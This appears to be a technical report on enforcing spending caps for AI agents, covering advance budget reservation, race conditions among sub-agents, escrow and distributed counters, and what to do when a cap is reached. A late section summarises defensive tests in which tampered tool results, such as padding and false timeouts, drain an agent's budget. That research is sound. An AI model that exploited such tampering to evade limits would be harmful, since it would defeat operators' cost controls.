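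As expected, step limits fail to hold a dollar cap, and Khan included them only because people use them for that purpose. A second test, with a cap of about half a cent, shows how far spending can exceed the cap under step limits. The table gives average spending as a percentage of the cap, usually over ten runs.

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, step limit of 20 | 118% | 881% | 606% |
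| CrewAI, limit of 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No completed runs |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LangGraph with cost monitor | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's library | 12% | 0% | 34% |

AutoGen's four turns cost a third of the cap with one model and nine times the cap with another. The tools that counted dollars controlled spending much better because they stopped after the call that crossed the limit.

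The library had 0% overspend with Claude Haiku 4.5 because it refused to start, as its estimate for the first call was already above the cap. The same may have happened in the two-cent test, because Khan elsewhere puts the estimated cost of one such call at more than three cents at Sonnet prices, six times the half-cent cap.

In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and a two-cent cap, the library allowed the first call and refused the second. Ye and Tan's system and an ordinary Python counter, which both reserve money in advance, did the same.

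On tasks with a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the library's estimator also did not overshoot in 30 runs. So the benefit comes from reserving budget in advance, which any competent programmer can add. The library's other features protect against mistakes when several agents share a budget.

The quality of the estimate matters more than the rest of the code. In the half-cent test, a simplified Python version of the library with a cruder estimator spent 168% of the cap with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 153% with Llama.

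### What the repeated runs add

Thirty out of thirty is weaker statistical evidence than it looks because the runs were nearly identical. Khan had set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero. Repeating almost the same run shows little about runs that go differently, and Khan suggests a cautious reading that counts each set of 30 as one observation.

Khan therefore ran advance reservation another 160 times, using two models and temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. There were no overshoots and no calls refused by mistake. If all 160 runs were independent, a true overshoot rate above about 2% would be unlikely, compared with 11% for 30 independent runs. The real figure for the 160 is a little higher than 2% because the runs at temperature 0 can't be treated as independent.

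These runs show that the estimates remain reliable when answers vary in wording and length. All of Khan's workloads were retry loops, so the runs don't show how the method performs on other kinds of work. Statistics hardly matter for the tools that check after a call, because an agent that keeps working until something stops it will almost always exceed its limit before the check.

### Reservation in deployed services

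According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the gateway now has reservation on by default and follows the same four steps, so Khan's figures for it are probably out of date. If a request doesn't set a maximum answer length, LiteLLM uses the model's configured limit.

There are several gaps:

- Some image and audio services have no price per token. LiteLLM can't reserve a cost for these and checks only the spending recorded so far.
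- A batch job arrives as a reference to a file, so LiteLLM can't work out its cost in advance. It records the cost when the batch finishes.
- The fast shared store that holds the running total can restart from an old copy and show too little spending. An optional setting checks the total against the main database and refuses requests if it can't confirm the figure.
- Budgets for individual models seem to act only after a call. LiteLLM's own test sets one at a ten-millionth of a dollar and expects the first request to succeed.

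Reservations can also get stuck. If the gateway never settles a finished call, the money stays reserved and later requests fail even though the budget isn't used up. LiteLLM suggests turning reservation off temporarily when this happens, which brings back the risk of overshoot.

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, applies the method to token quotas. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, Bedrock deducts the input tokens plus the maximum output when a request starts, adjusts the amount while the model writes, and returns the unused tokens at the end. Microsoft's documentation for Databricks, a data platform, also describes reserving output tokens before a request.

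If the caller sets no maximum output length, AWS reserves quota for the longest answer the model can write, which may be 64,000 tokens. In an example from *tpm rpm quota monitoring dashboard for amazon bedrock*, a request with 1,000 input tokens reserves 65,000 tokens of quota but produces an answer of only 100 tokens. Setting a realistic maximum is therefore the easiest way to avoid rejecting requests needlessly.

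A provider can also enforce a limit partway through an answer, because it can count the output as the model writes it. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, the model stops mid-answer on one type of Bedrock connection when the output quota runs out. This controls the length precisely, but the customer pays for an incomplete answer.

### The price of caution

By default, Khan's library reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. Over 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5 times, so a minority of very high reservations pulled the average up. The library reserves too much mainly because it estimates input tokens from the number of bytes in the request, although a token averages about four characters. It also reserves the full output allowance.

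Khan tested two tighter estimators:

| Estimator | Reserved, as a multiple of actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Request size with a safety margin (default) | 6.2 on average, median 2.5 | Negligible |
| Adaptive estimate | Median 2.1 | Negligible |
| Count from the model's tokenizer | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

The last row is too optimistic for many jobs, because an exact count of the input can't predict the length of the answer. In the $1.00 example, the input count was exact, but the reservation was still twice the cost of a call with a 1,000-token answer.

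Over-reserving doesn't cost money in itself when the provider bills for actual use. For an agent that makes one call at a time, it mainly blocks calls when the budget is nearly spent. Suppose each call costs 10 cents and the meter reserves 60. A $5 budget would cover 50 calls, but the meter blocks the 46th because only 50 cents remain.

Reservations restrict parallel work more. The same budget can hold only eight 60-cent reservations at once, so a ninth call has to wait or fail even if all nine would cost only 90 cents in total.

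Khan saw this effect when adding the library to Rig, an existing agent framework. With a five-cent cap, the library allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest. The agent had spent $0.0404, leaving almost a fifth of the budget, enough for about five more tasks at the same average cost. Without a cap, all 40 tasks would have cost about $0.073.

### When the reservation is too small

The proof that spending stays within the limit holds only if no call costs more than its reservation. The most serious threat to this condition is hidden reasoning, which the provider charges for but the user never sees. Khan reports that this reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and that the maximum output setting doesn't always limit it.

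If the call in the $1.00 example wrote 1,000 visible tokens and 20,000 hidden reasoning tokens, it would cost $0.345, nearly four times its $0.09 reservation. This can't happen if the provider's maximum includes reasoning tokens, so operators should check what the setting covers. If reasoning has a separate limit, the meter can add the cost of that limit to the reservation. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents.

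The input estimate can also be too low. Providers may add text to a request after the customer sends it, for example to describe the available tools. For Anthropic's models, the largest undercount Khan saw was by a factor of 1.88, which the library's safety factor of 2 only just covers. A price rise or a change in how the provider splits text into tokens would also make old estimates wrong.

Settlement has its own weakness, because it relies on the provider's report of what the call used. If the report is too low, the meter releases money that the agent has already spent. Khan simulated this with 1,000 sessions for each level of under-reporting and a two-cent cap:

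| Share of the true cost reported | Sessions over the cap | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 666 | 14% |
| A fifth | 1,000 | 138% |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 354% |

The meter can't detect the problem from the reports alone. Correcting the total against the true bill after every third call reduced the average overshoot in the one-fifth case to 23%, though 593 sessions still went over budget.

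An operator who doesn't trust the reports could also skip the release and count every reservation as spent. The cap would then hold as long as the reservations were large enough, but much of the budget would go unused. With reservations at Khan's average of 6.2 times the actual cost, a $5 budget would buy about 80 cents of work.

### Calls with an unknown outcome

Sometimes no report arrives. If the connection fails after the harness has sent a request, the provider may have received nothing, or it may have done the work and charged for it. Releasing the reservation would risk exceeding the limit, and repeating the request could mean paying twice.

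Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system that handles these cases explicitly. It runs agents much as an operating system runs programs. Before contacting an outside service, it saves the planned action and the reservation to a database in a single step, so both survive a crash. It then settles the call according to what it can establish:

| What the system knows | What it charges |
|---|---|
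| The call certainly never started | Nothing; it releases the reservation |
| The call ended and usage is available | The measured usage |
| The call may have started, but the outcome is unknown | The full reservation, unless it has a better measurement |

The system doesn't treat a timeout as proof that nothing happened, and it doesn't simply resend the request after a crash. It can ask the service for a receipt if the developer has set this up. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and the system can flag the task for a person to review.

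Zhang tested Agent libOS's recovery procedure by crashing the software at six points and comparing its database with a separate record of what the service had received. It passed all six tests, which required that the service never receive the same request twice. This is good evidence that the recovery procedure works, but not that the software can cap spending, because it counts calls, tokens and computing resources, not money. It also counts several attempts to reach a provider as one call, so its totals may not match the provider's.

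The same procedure would suit payments, where repeating an action does the most harm. If an agent sends $80 to a hotel and loses the connection, the system should keep the $80 reserved until it can find out whether the hotel was paid. Repeating the payment could mean paying $160 for an $80 booking.

The drawback is that failed calls can use up a budget even if the provider doesn't charge for them. Ten timeouts, each with a reservation of $0.09, would take $0.90 from a $1.00 budget. Khan's library has the same drawback because it keeps the whole reservation when a call fails.

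### Limits that rely on delayed totals

Many services compare each request with a slightly outdated total instead of reserving money. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced dollar limits for its AI Gateway, which by default blocks further requests when a budget runs out (Cloudflare, 2026).

Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, by contrast, warns that a burst of simultaneous requests can exceed a limit. The gateway checks each request against the budget but records its cost only once the request is complete. The documentation calls the limits "eventually consistent", meaning that the total catches up after a delay. For example, if spending stands at $99.90 out of $100 and 50 requests costing 9 cents each arrive together, all of them pass the check and the total reaches $104.40. The gateway also estimates costs from token counts and list prices, so the provider's bill may differ.

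A limit labeled "hard" in a product's settings can still be exceeded. The source code of liter-llm, a library for calling models, describes its "hard" limit as best-effort because the library records each cost after the response, so calls already in progress can exceed the limit together.

Cloud billing data lags much further behind, by more than a day on Google Cloud. A cap based on day-old billing data might have counted almost none of the DN42 agent's spending before the operator shut the agent down.

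### A bound on the overshoot

The maximum overshoot of a delayed limit can be calculated in advance. When true spending reaches the limit, some calls are already running, including the one that takes spending to the limit. If there are n of these calls and each can cost at most m, together they can add at most n × m.

The agent can also start new calls until the block takes effect. Let d be this delay, covering both the time the meter needs to notice the spending and the time the system needs to start refusing requests. Let s be the fastest rate at which new calls can commit money. They can add at most s × d, so

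overshoot ≤ s × d + n × m.

With one agent, no delay and a check after each call, the first term is zero and n is 1, so the overshoot is at most the cost of one call. This matches what Khan saw with the tools that counted dollars.

The other cases in the table use the average spending rates from the incidents described earlier and an illustrative gateway. Faster bursts would raise the figures.

| Case | Spending rate | Delay | Running calls | Possible overshoot |
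|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 9-cent calls | Irrelevant | None | 1 | $0.09 |
| Busy gateway, 9-cent calls | $9 a minute | 10 seconds | 50 | $6.00 |
| Accounting agent | $830 a minute | 5 minutes | 1 | About $4,150 |
| DN42 servers | $272 an hour | 24 hours | None | About $6,500 |

Rented servers have no final cost to settle because they keep running up charges until someone shuts them down. A system could still reserve money for them one hour at a time and shut them down when the budget can't cover the next hour.

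Reservation removes both terms of the bound if every reservation is large enough and is added to the shared total immediately. Calls in progress then already count against the limit, and new calls are checked against an up-to-date total. Any remaining overshoot comes from calls that cost more than the meter reserved for them.

Where reservation isn't available, the operator can set the cap below the most they are willing to spend. For the busy gateway, a cap of $94 would keep spending within $100. This doesn't work if the possible overshoot is larger than the budget, as it would be for a $100 limit on the DN42 servers with a day's delay.

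The remaining option is to slow the agent down with a rate limit, which reduces how much it can spend before a delayed cap takes effect. With a token bucket that allows a burst of 10 calls and refills at 10 a minute, the accounting agent could start at most 60 calls in five minutes. At about $3.33 per call, the overshoot would be around $200 instead of $4,150.

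## Do limits hold when work is shared among agents and sessions?

Suppose three sub-agents share a budget of 60 units, and each is about to make a model call that uses 23. All three check the budget before any usage is recorded, so each sees 60 units left and makes its call. Together they use 69 units. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on the order in which steps finish. Agents are prone to it because a model call can take many seconds, and any sub-agent that checks the budget during the call sees the old balance.

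### Five versions of one program

Using Claude Haiku 4.5, Khan built one version with this race condition and four that guard against it. Each version ran 30 times with three sub-agents working at once. The four guarded versions required 31 thousandths of a cent to be available for each call, although a call normally cost 23 thousandths.

| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Average spent | Runs over budget |
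|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock (Python) | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Python) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Rust) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided budget (Rust) | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided budget (Rust) | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. The first sub-agent reserved 31 units, which left 29, so the program refused the other two. Once the first call settled at 23, the balance rose to 37, and a sub-agent that retried could have made a second call.

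Splitting a budget of 60 units among three sub-agents gave each 20, less than a call uses, so no work got done. With 100 units, each had 33 and all three calls went through.

The locked Rust version spent so little because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt, so it isn't exactly comparable to the others. The 30 repetitions were also nearly identical, and they show how the race works, not how often it happens.

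In another test with several budgets, the unguarded version overspent only when the three calls together cost more than the budget, so a developer who tests with a large budget may never notice the fault.

### A budget that code cannot copy

The divided versions give the budget an affine type, so code can use each budget value at most once. With an ordinary number, a program can hand 60 to three sub-agents, and each then has its own 60. In Rust, giving an affine value to a sub-agent moves it, and the compiler rejects any later line that uses the original variable.

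Spending from Khan's budget follows the same rule. Reserving 31 units from a budget of 100 uses up the old value and returns a new one worth 69. Splitting a budget uses up the parent's value and returns two smaller ones, which the program can later merge.

Khan wrote three versions of the faulty program in Rust. One gave the same budget to two sub-agents, one tried to copy the budget, and one kept using the parent's budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three.

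The affine type protects against a programmer's mistake, because a change that reuses the old budget won't compile. The locked versions kept to their budgets just as well, but only because someone had written the lock correctly. If a colleague later adds a sub-agent that skips the lock, the program still runs and the race condition returns.

The cost guarantee is no stronger, because the compiler checks how the code handles the budget but doesn't check prices. If a call reserves 31 units and costs 50, spending can exceed the budget in either version. Code that is allowed to create budgets can create any number of them, so Khan restricts that operation to an approved list of files. Code may discard a budget unspent, which is safe because it can only lower the total.

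The protection also applies only within one running program. If two servers each run a copy, each can create a budget of 60. Few current agents could use the type. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust, and most of the incidents involve Python, which has no affine types.

### The conservation law

Agent Contracts, Ye and Tan's framework, sets a rule for dividing a budget, called a conservation law. If a parent agent with budget B gives its n sub-agents budgets b_1 to b_n, then

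b_1 + b_2 + … + b_n ≤ B.

The parent can divide the money equally, by the expected difficulty of each task, or by what the sub-agents request. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for surprises and returning unused money to a common pool. With a $10 budget, a parent might keep $1 in the pool and give three sub-agents $3 each. If the first finishes after spending $1, it returns $2 and the pool grows to $3.

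Ye and Tan tested the law on 50 research topics. For each topic, one agent gathered material, a second analysed it and a third wrote a report. The agents' allowances could total at most 100,000 tokens, and the first agent could make at most six web searches. Ye and Tan report no violations in the 50 trials. In one trial, however, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it.

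Both statements can be true because the law in this test applied to allowances, which the system checked when it handed them out. Suppose the allowances were 40,000, 30,000 and 30,000 tokens. The extra 16,000 tokens broke one agent's limit, but the allowances still added up to 100,000. If all three agents had overrun by the same 40%, they would have used 140,000 tokens without violating the law.

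Ye and Tan also state the law in a second form, in which the agents' actual use must not exceed B. This follows from the first form only if every agent stays within its allowance. Their monitor counted a call's tokens only after the call returned, so it couldn't guarantee that agents would stay within their allowances. Reserving the maximum number of tokens each call could use would provide that guarantee.

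The agents worked in sequence, so the pipeline didn't test the race between sub-agents. Budgets seemed to make results more consistent, but much of that effect came from one run without budgets that failed badly. The variance in report quality was 26.7 times lower with budgets, but only 1.4 times lower once Ye and Tan excluded that run.

### When an allowance comes back too early

Returning unused money creates another way to overspend. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a coordinator may make two payments and gives one to each of two workers, A and B:

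1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes back its allowance.
4. B receives that allowance and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have now made three payments on a budget for two, although the allowances on record never added up to more than two.

Like Agent libOS, Zhu and Wang's design treats a timeout as an unknown result rather than a failure. It keeps A's allowance charged until the payment service confirms the result or proves that the payment never happened and never will. Every allowance carries a generation number to make that proof possible. When the coordinator replaces an allowance, the gateway starts refusing new requests with the old number. A request the gateway had already accepted may still complete, so it stays charged. If no answer ever arrives,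 the system can write off the money but can't reuse it.

Budgets can also grow by mistake when branches of a task rejoin. Suppose two sub-agents pass their work to a reviewer, each with a reference to the same $20. If the reviewer adds the two, it has $40 to spend. The design therefore tracks which part of the original budget each balance came from and merges only balances that don't overlap.

Zhu and Wang prove that spending stays within the original budget under these rules. The proof assumes that every paid action goes through the gateway and that no action costs more than its reservation. Their experiments involved simulated crashes and lost messages on a small test system, without live models or production services.

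### One counter or separate allowances

A shared counter lets any agent draw on the whole budget. But every agent has to be able to reach the counter, and a busy agent can use up the money before others get a turn. Khan ran four sub-agents on one five-cent pool in the Rig framework. They stayed within the cap, spending four cents, but one made 11 calls while another made 2.

Separate allowances prevent one agent from using up another's money, and the agents don't have to wait for each other. But, as with prepaid credentials, other agents can't use the money left in one allowance until someone moves it. In Khan's 60-unit test, the divided budget allowed no calls, while the locked counter allowed one.

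Database designers faced the same choice long before agent developers did. INESC TEC's *Handling update hotspots in distributed database systems* lists prepaid phone plans, ticket sales and stock counts as cases where many users change one number that must not cross a limit. Locking such a number can severely reduce how many requests a system handles. Holding the lock for the whole job is the worst approach. If a model call takes 20 seconds and the agent keeps the budget locked throughout, only three calls a minute can go through, however many agents are waiting.

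### Escrow

*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) avoids this by setting aside part of the total for each job. The database stays locked only long enough to record the amount. The job can run for as long as it needs, even if it has to wait for a person's decision, while other jobs draw on the rest. When the job ends, the database applies the change or cancels it.

Suppose an account holds $100, and two jobs reserve $30 and $50. Until they finish, the final balance could be as low as $20, if both go ahead, or as high as $100, if both are cancelled. The database can reserve up to $20 for a third job, but it has to refuse a request for $25 because the money might not be there. In general, it accepts a request only if it could still fulfil every earlier reservation, whatever order the jobs finish in. Agent meters make reservations before a model call in much the same way.

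Every request in this example still goes to one account. Services that run in several regions often keep a copy of their data in each one, and contacting the other copies before every change is slow. A bounded counter extends escrow to this case. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) explains that each copy gets a share of the spending limit, and the shares add up to no more than that limit. A copy can then approve spending from its own share without contacting the others.

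Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, use the example of a counter that stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, which leaves 30 units to divide among three copies. In dollars, the shares might change as follows:

| Event | US East | US West | Europe | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy gets an equal share | $10 | $10 | $10 | $30 |
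| The copies approve $5, $4 and $2 | $5 | $6 | $8 | $19 |
| Europe transfers $3 to US East | $8 | $6 | $5 | $19 |
| US East approves $8 | $0 | $6 | $5 | $11 |

If the connections between the copies now fail, US West and Europe can keep spending their own shares, but neither can approve a $7 payment, even though $11 is left in total.

The limit holds because only the copy that holds a share can spend it or transfer it. Each copy therefore has a record of every reduction in its own share. It may not yet have a record of a transfer from another copy, but this only makes it allow less spending than it could.

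Balegas and colleagues tested bounded counters on Amazon servers in the eastern US, the western US and Europe. For comparison, they ran an ordinary counter that read the balance and then subtracted from it, as Khan's faulty program did. The bounded counters never went over the limit, but the ordinary counter did, and by more as the number of users grew.

They also tested a counter that kept all its data in one place and rejected conflicting updates. It stayed within the limit, but half of its operations failed with 100 users and 90% failed with 200. The better of their two bounded counter designs avoided these failures and added only about 2 milliseconds to a typical request. Some requests took longer because a copy had to obtain a larger share first, which happened more often as the total ran low.

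Gateways that must keep working while disconnected can stay within a shared budget only if it is divided among them in advance. Zhu and Wang give a short proof. Suppose two gateways lose contact when $1 is left and has not been assigned to either. If only one of them gets a request for $1, it has to approve it, since it is supposed to keep working. If both get such a request, neither can tell that the other has one too, so both approve and the total spent is $2.

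A shared counter with short reservations is usually better for sub-agents working in one place. Updating it can take milliseconds, which hardly matters when a model call takes seconds. Separate shares are more useful when agents work in distant regions, might lose contact with the counter, or must be prevented from spending one another's money.

### Docker's budgets and the scope of a limit

A counter without race conditions can still fail to cap the intended total if it covers too little of the work. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and working time in the company's tool for running agents. A developer can set one budget for a whole run, or name a budget and assign it to several agents.

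Agents assigned to the same named budget share one spending limit. In Docker's example, two agents share a total of three cents. Docker says that giving each agent a separate copy of the budget would let a run multiply its limit by adding sub-agents. The budget also includes the easily overlooked cost of summarising a long history.

Spending is counted per session. The count continues across all the messages in one conversation and resets to zero in the next, so a $5 budget allows $50 over ten sessions. Docker describes the budget as a ceiling for each session, not a lifetime quota.

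Restarting the server also resets the budget, because Docker keeps its count of spending only in memory. The count returns to zero even if the server reloads the old conversation and its recorded cost. An agent that had spent $4.90 of its $5 limit could then spend another $5. If a fault made the server crash once an hour and the agent resumed each time, it could spend $120 in a day.

Docker's limits don't count all spending. They don't apply to agents that run in another company's harness, and a model without a listed price adds nothing to the dollar total, although Docker displays a warning. Docker also checks the limits only between turns, so the last turn can exceed them.

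These budgets suit a developer who wants to keep one experiment from using too much, but a company that wants to limit an employee's agents to $50 a day needs a spending total that persists across sessions.

### Several providers, several accounts and long tasks

An agent may use one provider's models for reasoning, another's for images, and rented servers from a third company. If each provider enforces a cap of $200, the task can cost $600. Lowering each cap to about $67 keeps the total near $200, but then the agent can't spend one provider's unused budget at another. A second account at the same provider causes the same problem if each account has its own cap.

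A ledger outside the providers can hold one total for all of them, but the harness or gateway has to report every charge to it. The ledger also needs a common unit. Dollars work for most bills if the prices are correct. Zhu and Wang keep separate totals for different resources and don't let one substitute for another unless someone has approved an exchange rate.

Long tasks outlast the sessions, servers and sub-agents that work on them. Ye and Tan retell the story of a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification. The loop ran unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000, or about $4,270 a day. A daily cap of $500 would have reduced the loss to $5,500, while a $500 cap on the whole task would have stopped the loop after about three hours at the average rate.

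A cap on a whole task can use a shared ledger and an ID, as TokenOps does for a run, but the total has to persist across restarts. Every session working on the task must use the same ID, and so must any sub-agent that replaces a crashed one. A task with no planned end, such as sorting incoming email, also needs a daily or monthly limit, because it would eventually use up any fixed total.

### A total for a person or an organisation

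A limit on a person has to cover every session, key, card and account that the person's agents use. A trusted program, not the agent, must link each of these to the right person. If twenty employees share one agent, the program should count each request against the limit of the employee who made it. If it counted every request against the limit of the agent's owner, reaching that limit could stop everyone's work.

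The organisation also has to control who can create new budgets. Starting a new session in Docker adds an allowance that didn't exist before, as does calling the operation that creates money in Khan's library. If an employee's limit is $50 a day, each new session should take its $5 out of that $50. After ten sessions, an eleventh would have to wait until an earlier one returned unused money or until the next day. Zhu and Wang likewise require that the system issue each original budget only once.

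Each charge has to count against the limits for the task, the employee and the company, as in a tree of Linux control groups. Passing a task to a sub-agent must not reset any of these counts. The same rule applies to Muruaga's harm budgets.

With thousands of agents, the company's total could be updated so often that it slows the database, and escrow can help here too. A company with a limit of $20,000 might give $4,000 to each of four regional gateways and keep $4,000 in reserve. Each gateway can approve requests from its own share and ask for more as it runs low. If a gateway loses contact with the others, it can approve at most what is left of its share.

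Spending that bypasses the gateways can still escape the limit, for example when an employee connects an agent to a personal card or a private account.

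## What should happen when the limit is reached?

Suppose an agent is moving 200 customers from an old billing system to a new one. For each customer, it opens a new account, copies the payment details and closes the old account. Each step costs 1 cent, so the job costs $6, but the operator has set a limit of $5. The agent reaches the limit after 500 steps, when it has moved 166 customers. The 167th has payment details in both systems and will pay twice if both send bills. The other 33 are still in the old system.

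What happens next depends on the operator's choice of response:

| Response | What it protects | What happens to the move |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The work | The agent finishes, $1 over the limit |
| Slow down | Time for someone to step in | The agent still finishes $1 over, but later |
| Switch to a cheaper model | The work and some of the money | The agent may finish for less, with more risk of wrong payment details |
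| Pause for a person | The money and the agent's history | The 167th customer has two accounts until someone responds |
| Refuse new actions | The money | The agent can report the problem but can't close the old account |
| End the run | The money | The 167th customer has two accounts, and the next run has to work out who has moved |

Only the last three cap the total, so warnings and slowdowns are more useful before the limit than at it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an ordinary program fails when it runs out of resources, but an agent could simplify its approach, accept lower quality or ask for more. The agent has to start adapting before it reaches the limit, while it has enough budget left for the change to help.

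Operators can combine responses. Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* shows how to send an email when spending reaches 80% of a monthly budget and revoke access to the agents at another threshold.

### Keeping money back to clean up

The harness in the example checked the budget before each step. If it had checked before each customer, it would have stopped at $4.98, because the remaining 2 cents couldn't cover the next customer's three steps. It would have moved 166 customers and left nobody with two accounts.

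*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to tool calls in general. The system groups actions that must take effect together and makes a group final only when its record is complete and no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. In tests with deliberate faults, it helped agents recover more cleanly.

If a job doesn't divide so neatly, the agent may have to undo what it started. *Planarian* (2026) describes software that records a compensating action for each change to an outside service, such as deleting an account the agent has opened, and runs these actions to return to an earlier state. But compensation can fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't really be undone. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered included a way to roll back changes.

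Cleaning up also costs money, so part of the limit has to be kept for it. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, do this with a time limit W, which they divide into time for work and a reserve r for winding down:

(W − r) + r = W.

With a limit of 1,000 seconds and a reserve of 100, work stops at 900 seconds. The agent then has one turn to write down what it did and what remains. Without such a note, the next run starts from the same point with the same budget, so a job that needs two budgets might never finish. Granting an extra turn after the limit would also produce a note, but the real limit would then be W plus an unknown amount. (The program that checks the agent's work has a separate allowance, so a whole run can still take up to 2W in their software.)

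An emergency stop gets no reserve in this design, because an operator who uses it wants the agent to stop immediately.

In the billing example, a note wouldn't prevent the double payment. The reserve would have to cover closing the old account, and the harness should restrict it to cleanup actions. Otherwise, the agent could use it on the next customer.

### Anthropic's session budgets

Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a hard dollar cap that pauses a run without ending it. The cap is available for sessions of Managed Agents, which run on Anthropic's servers. It counts model tokens, web searches and running time at list prices.

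The platform checks the total before each model request. Once the total reaches the cap, the session goes idle but keeps its history and files. It still accepts the result of a tool call already under way, but it rejects new messages. When the developer raises or removes the cap, work resumes automatically.

In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that researches a software market. Avilla deliberately set the cap too low, at 10 cents. The session paused at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls, when the agent was still gathering sources and had written nothing. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent continued from where it had stopped and finished at $1.83. Ending the run at 12 cents would have wasted the research it had already done.

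The extra 2 cents came from the request that crossed the cap. If several agents share a session, each can overshoot by one request.

A developer can add a cap only when creating the session, so removing it is permanent. For agents that start on a schedule, the cap applies separately to each session. It doesn't count purchases or servers rented elsewhere.

On other services, a "pause" can be more destructive. One of AWS's optional early controls pauses the most expensive resources in a project. Pausing a customized AI model that runs on reserved capacity deletes its weights, so the customer has to train it again. The control also stops databases, but they restart automatically after seven days, and AWS has to stop them again if spending is still too high. On Google Cloud, services can take up to an hour to work normally again after someone lifts a cap.

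### A wallet that refills itself

A prepaid balance normally stops spending when it runs out, but automatic refills remove that limit. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, had set up a wallet for AI use that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it was empty (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*). At dinner, he noticed that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost him $1,000.

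When a wallet is empty or a session reaches its cap, the agent has used all the money set aside for it. Anthropic's session then pauses until someone approves more, whereas Jenkins's wallet charged the card without approval. The $1,000 limited the size of each charge but not the number of charges, so at one refill every weekend he would spend $52,000 a year.

A limit on refills would fix this. If a wallet starts the month with $1,000 and allows two refills, the agent can't spend more than $3,000 that month.

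### Hard caps by default

Willison argued in October 2026 that services which charge by use should have a hard cap unless the customer removes it. Agents make it easy to create programs that cost money, and the people creating them often have little experience of such bills. A warning email sent at midnight doesn't help someone who is asleep while a faulty program spends thousands of dollars. Willison proposes a prominent checkbox that lets customers remove the cap and accept responsibility for later charges.

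The usual objection to stopping service at the limit is that businesses don't want their services to fail because of a budget. Cui (2023), in *The Sky's the Limit*, made this case about AWS before agents were common, arguing that a company that had just lost money through a mistake would also lose customers to an outage. Cui added that many companies barely understand their cloud spending, so they would struggle to choose the right limit.

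Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would probably prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He offers no data for this, and the answer must depend on how much money an outage would lose. An online shop that takes $5,000 an hour would lose more from a three-hour outage than from a $10,000 bill, while someone with a hobby project would lose almost nothing.

Cui also supported spending limits on individual services, as long as customers had to switch them on. The two positions therefore differ mainly on what happens to people who never look at the setting. A default cap protects them from an unlimited bill, but it can cause an outage that lasts until they raise the cap. The default cap seems better for new and small customers, and an established business can tick the box. It can also keep its agents on a separate account, so that a cap on them doesn't take down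 its website.

### When anyone can use up the budget

If strangers can make an agent spend money, a hard cap also lets them shut it down. Suppose a shop's support agent has a limit of $500 a day, and each message costs 50 cents to answer. One person could send 1,000 messages and leave every other customer without support for the rest of the day. Removing the cap would keep the agent running but let the same person run up an unlimited bill.

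The simplest answer is to add a smaller limit for each customer. If that limit were $2, an attacker would need 250 accounts to use up the $500. The shop could also reserve part of the total for existing customers, so that new accounts can't use it. A control catalogue from FINOS, an open-source group for the finance industry, recommends rate limits at gateways and alerts for unusual spending. Rate limits slow an attack but don't prevent it, so someone still has to respond to the alerts.

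Another option is to release money in stages. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that authorised more spending when a task made progress. Agents completed 22 of 24 tasks under this policy, compared with 13 under a fixed cap of 10 cents. A higher fixed cap would probably have let more tasks finish too, so the comparison shows the harm of a tight cap more clearly than the value of tracking progress. The policy also depends on a measure of progress that an attacker can't fake.

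Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, check progress against the company's own records, such as an order database, instead of trusting the agent or its tools. They also set aside part of the total token cap for recovering from interruptions. Nothing can refill this pool, because an attacker could otherwise interrupt the agent repeatedly to get it new budgets. They tested the design on simulated customer service tasks with tampered tool results:

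| Attack | Tasks completed with recovery | Tasks completed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Padding that stays in the agent's context | 58% | 21% |
| One oversized tool result | 64% | 23% |
| False timeout errors | 55% | 31% |

Recovery used less than 40% of the pool in each case. But the limits made the strongest padding attack more disruptive. Agents under the full design completed 43% of tasks, while agents without these limits completed 57% and used about 29% more tokens.

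### What a tighter budget costs in quality

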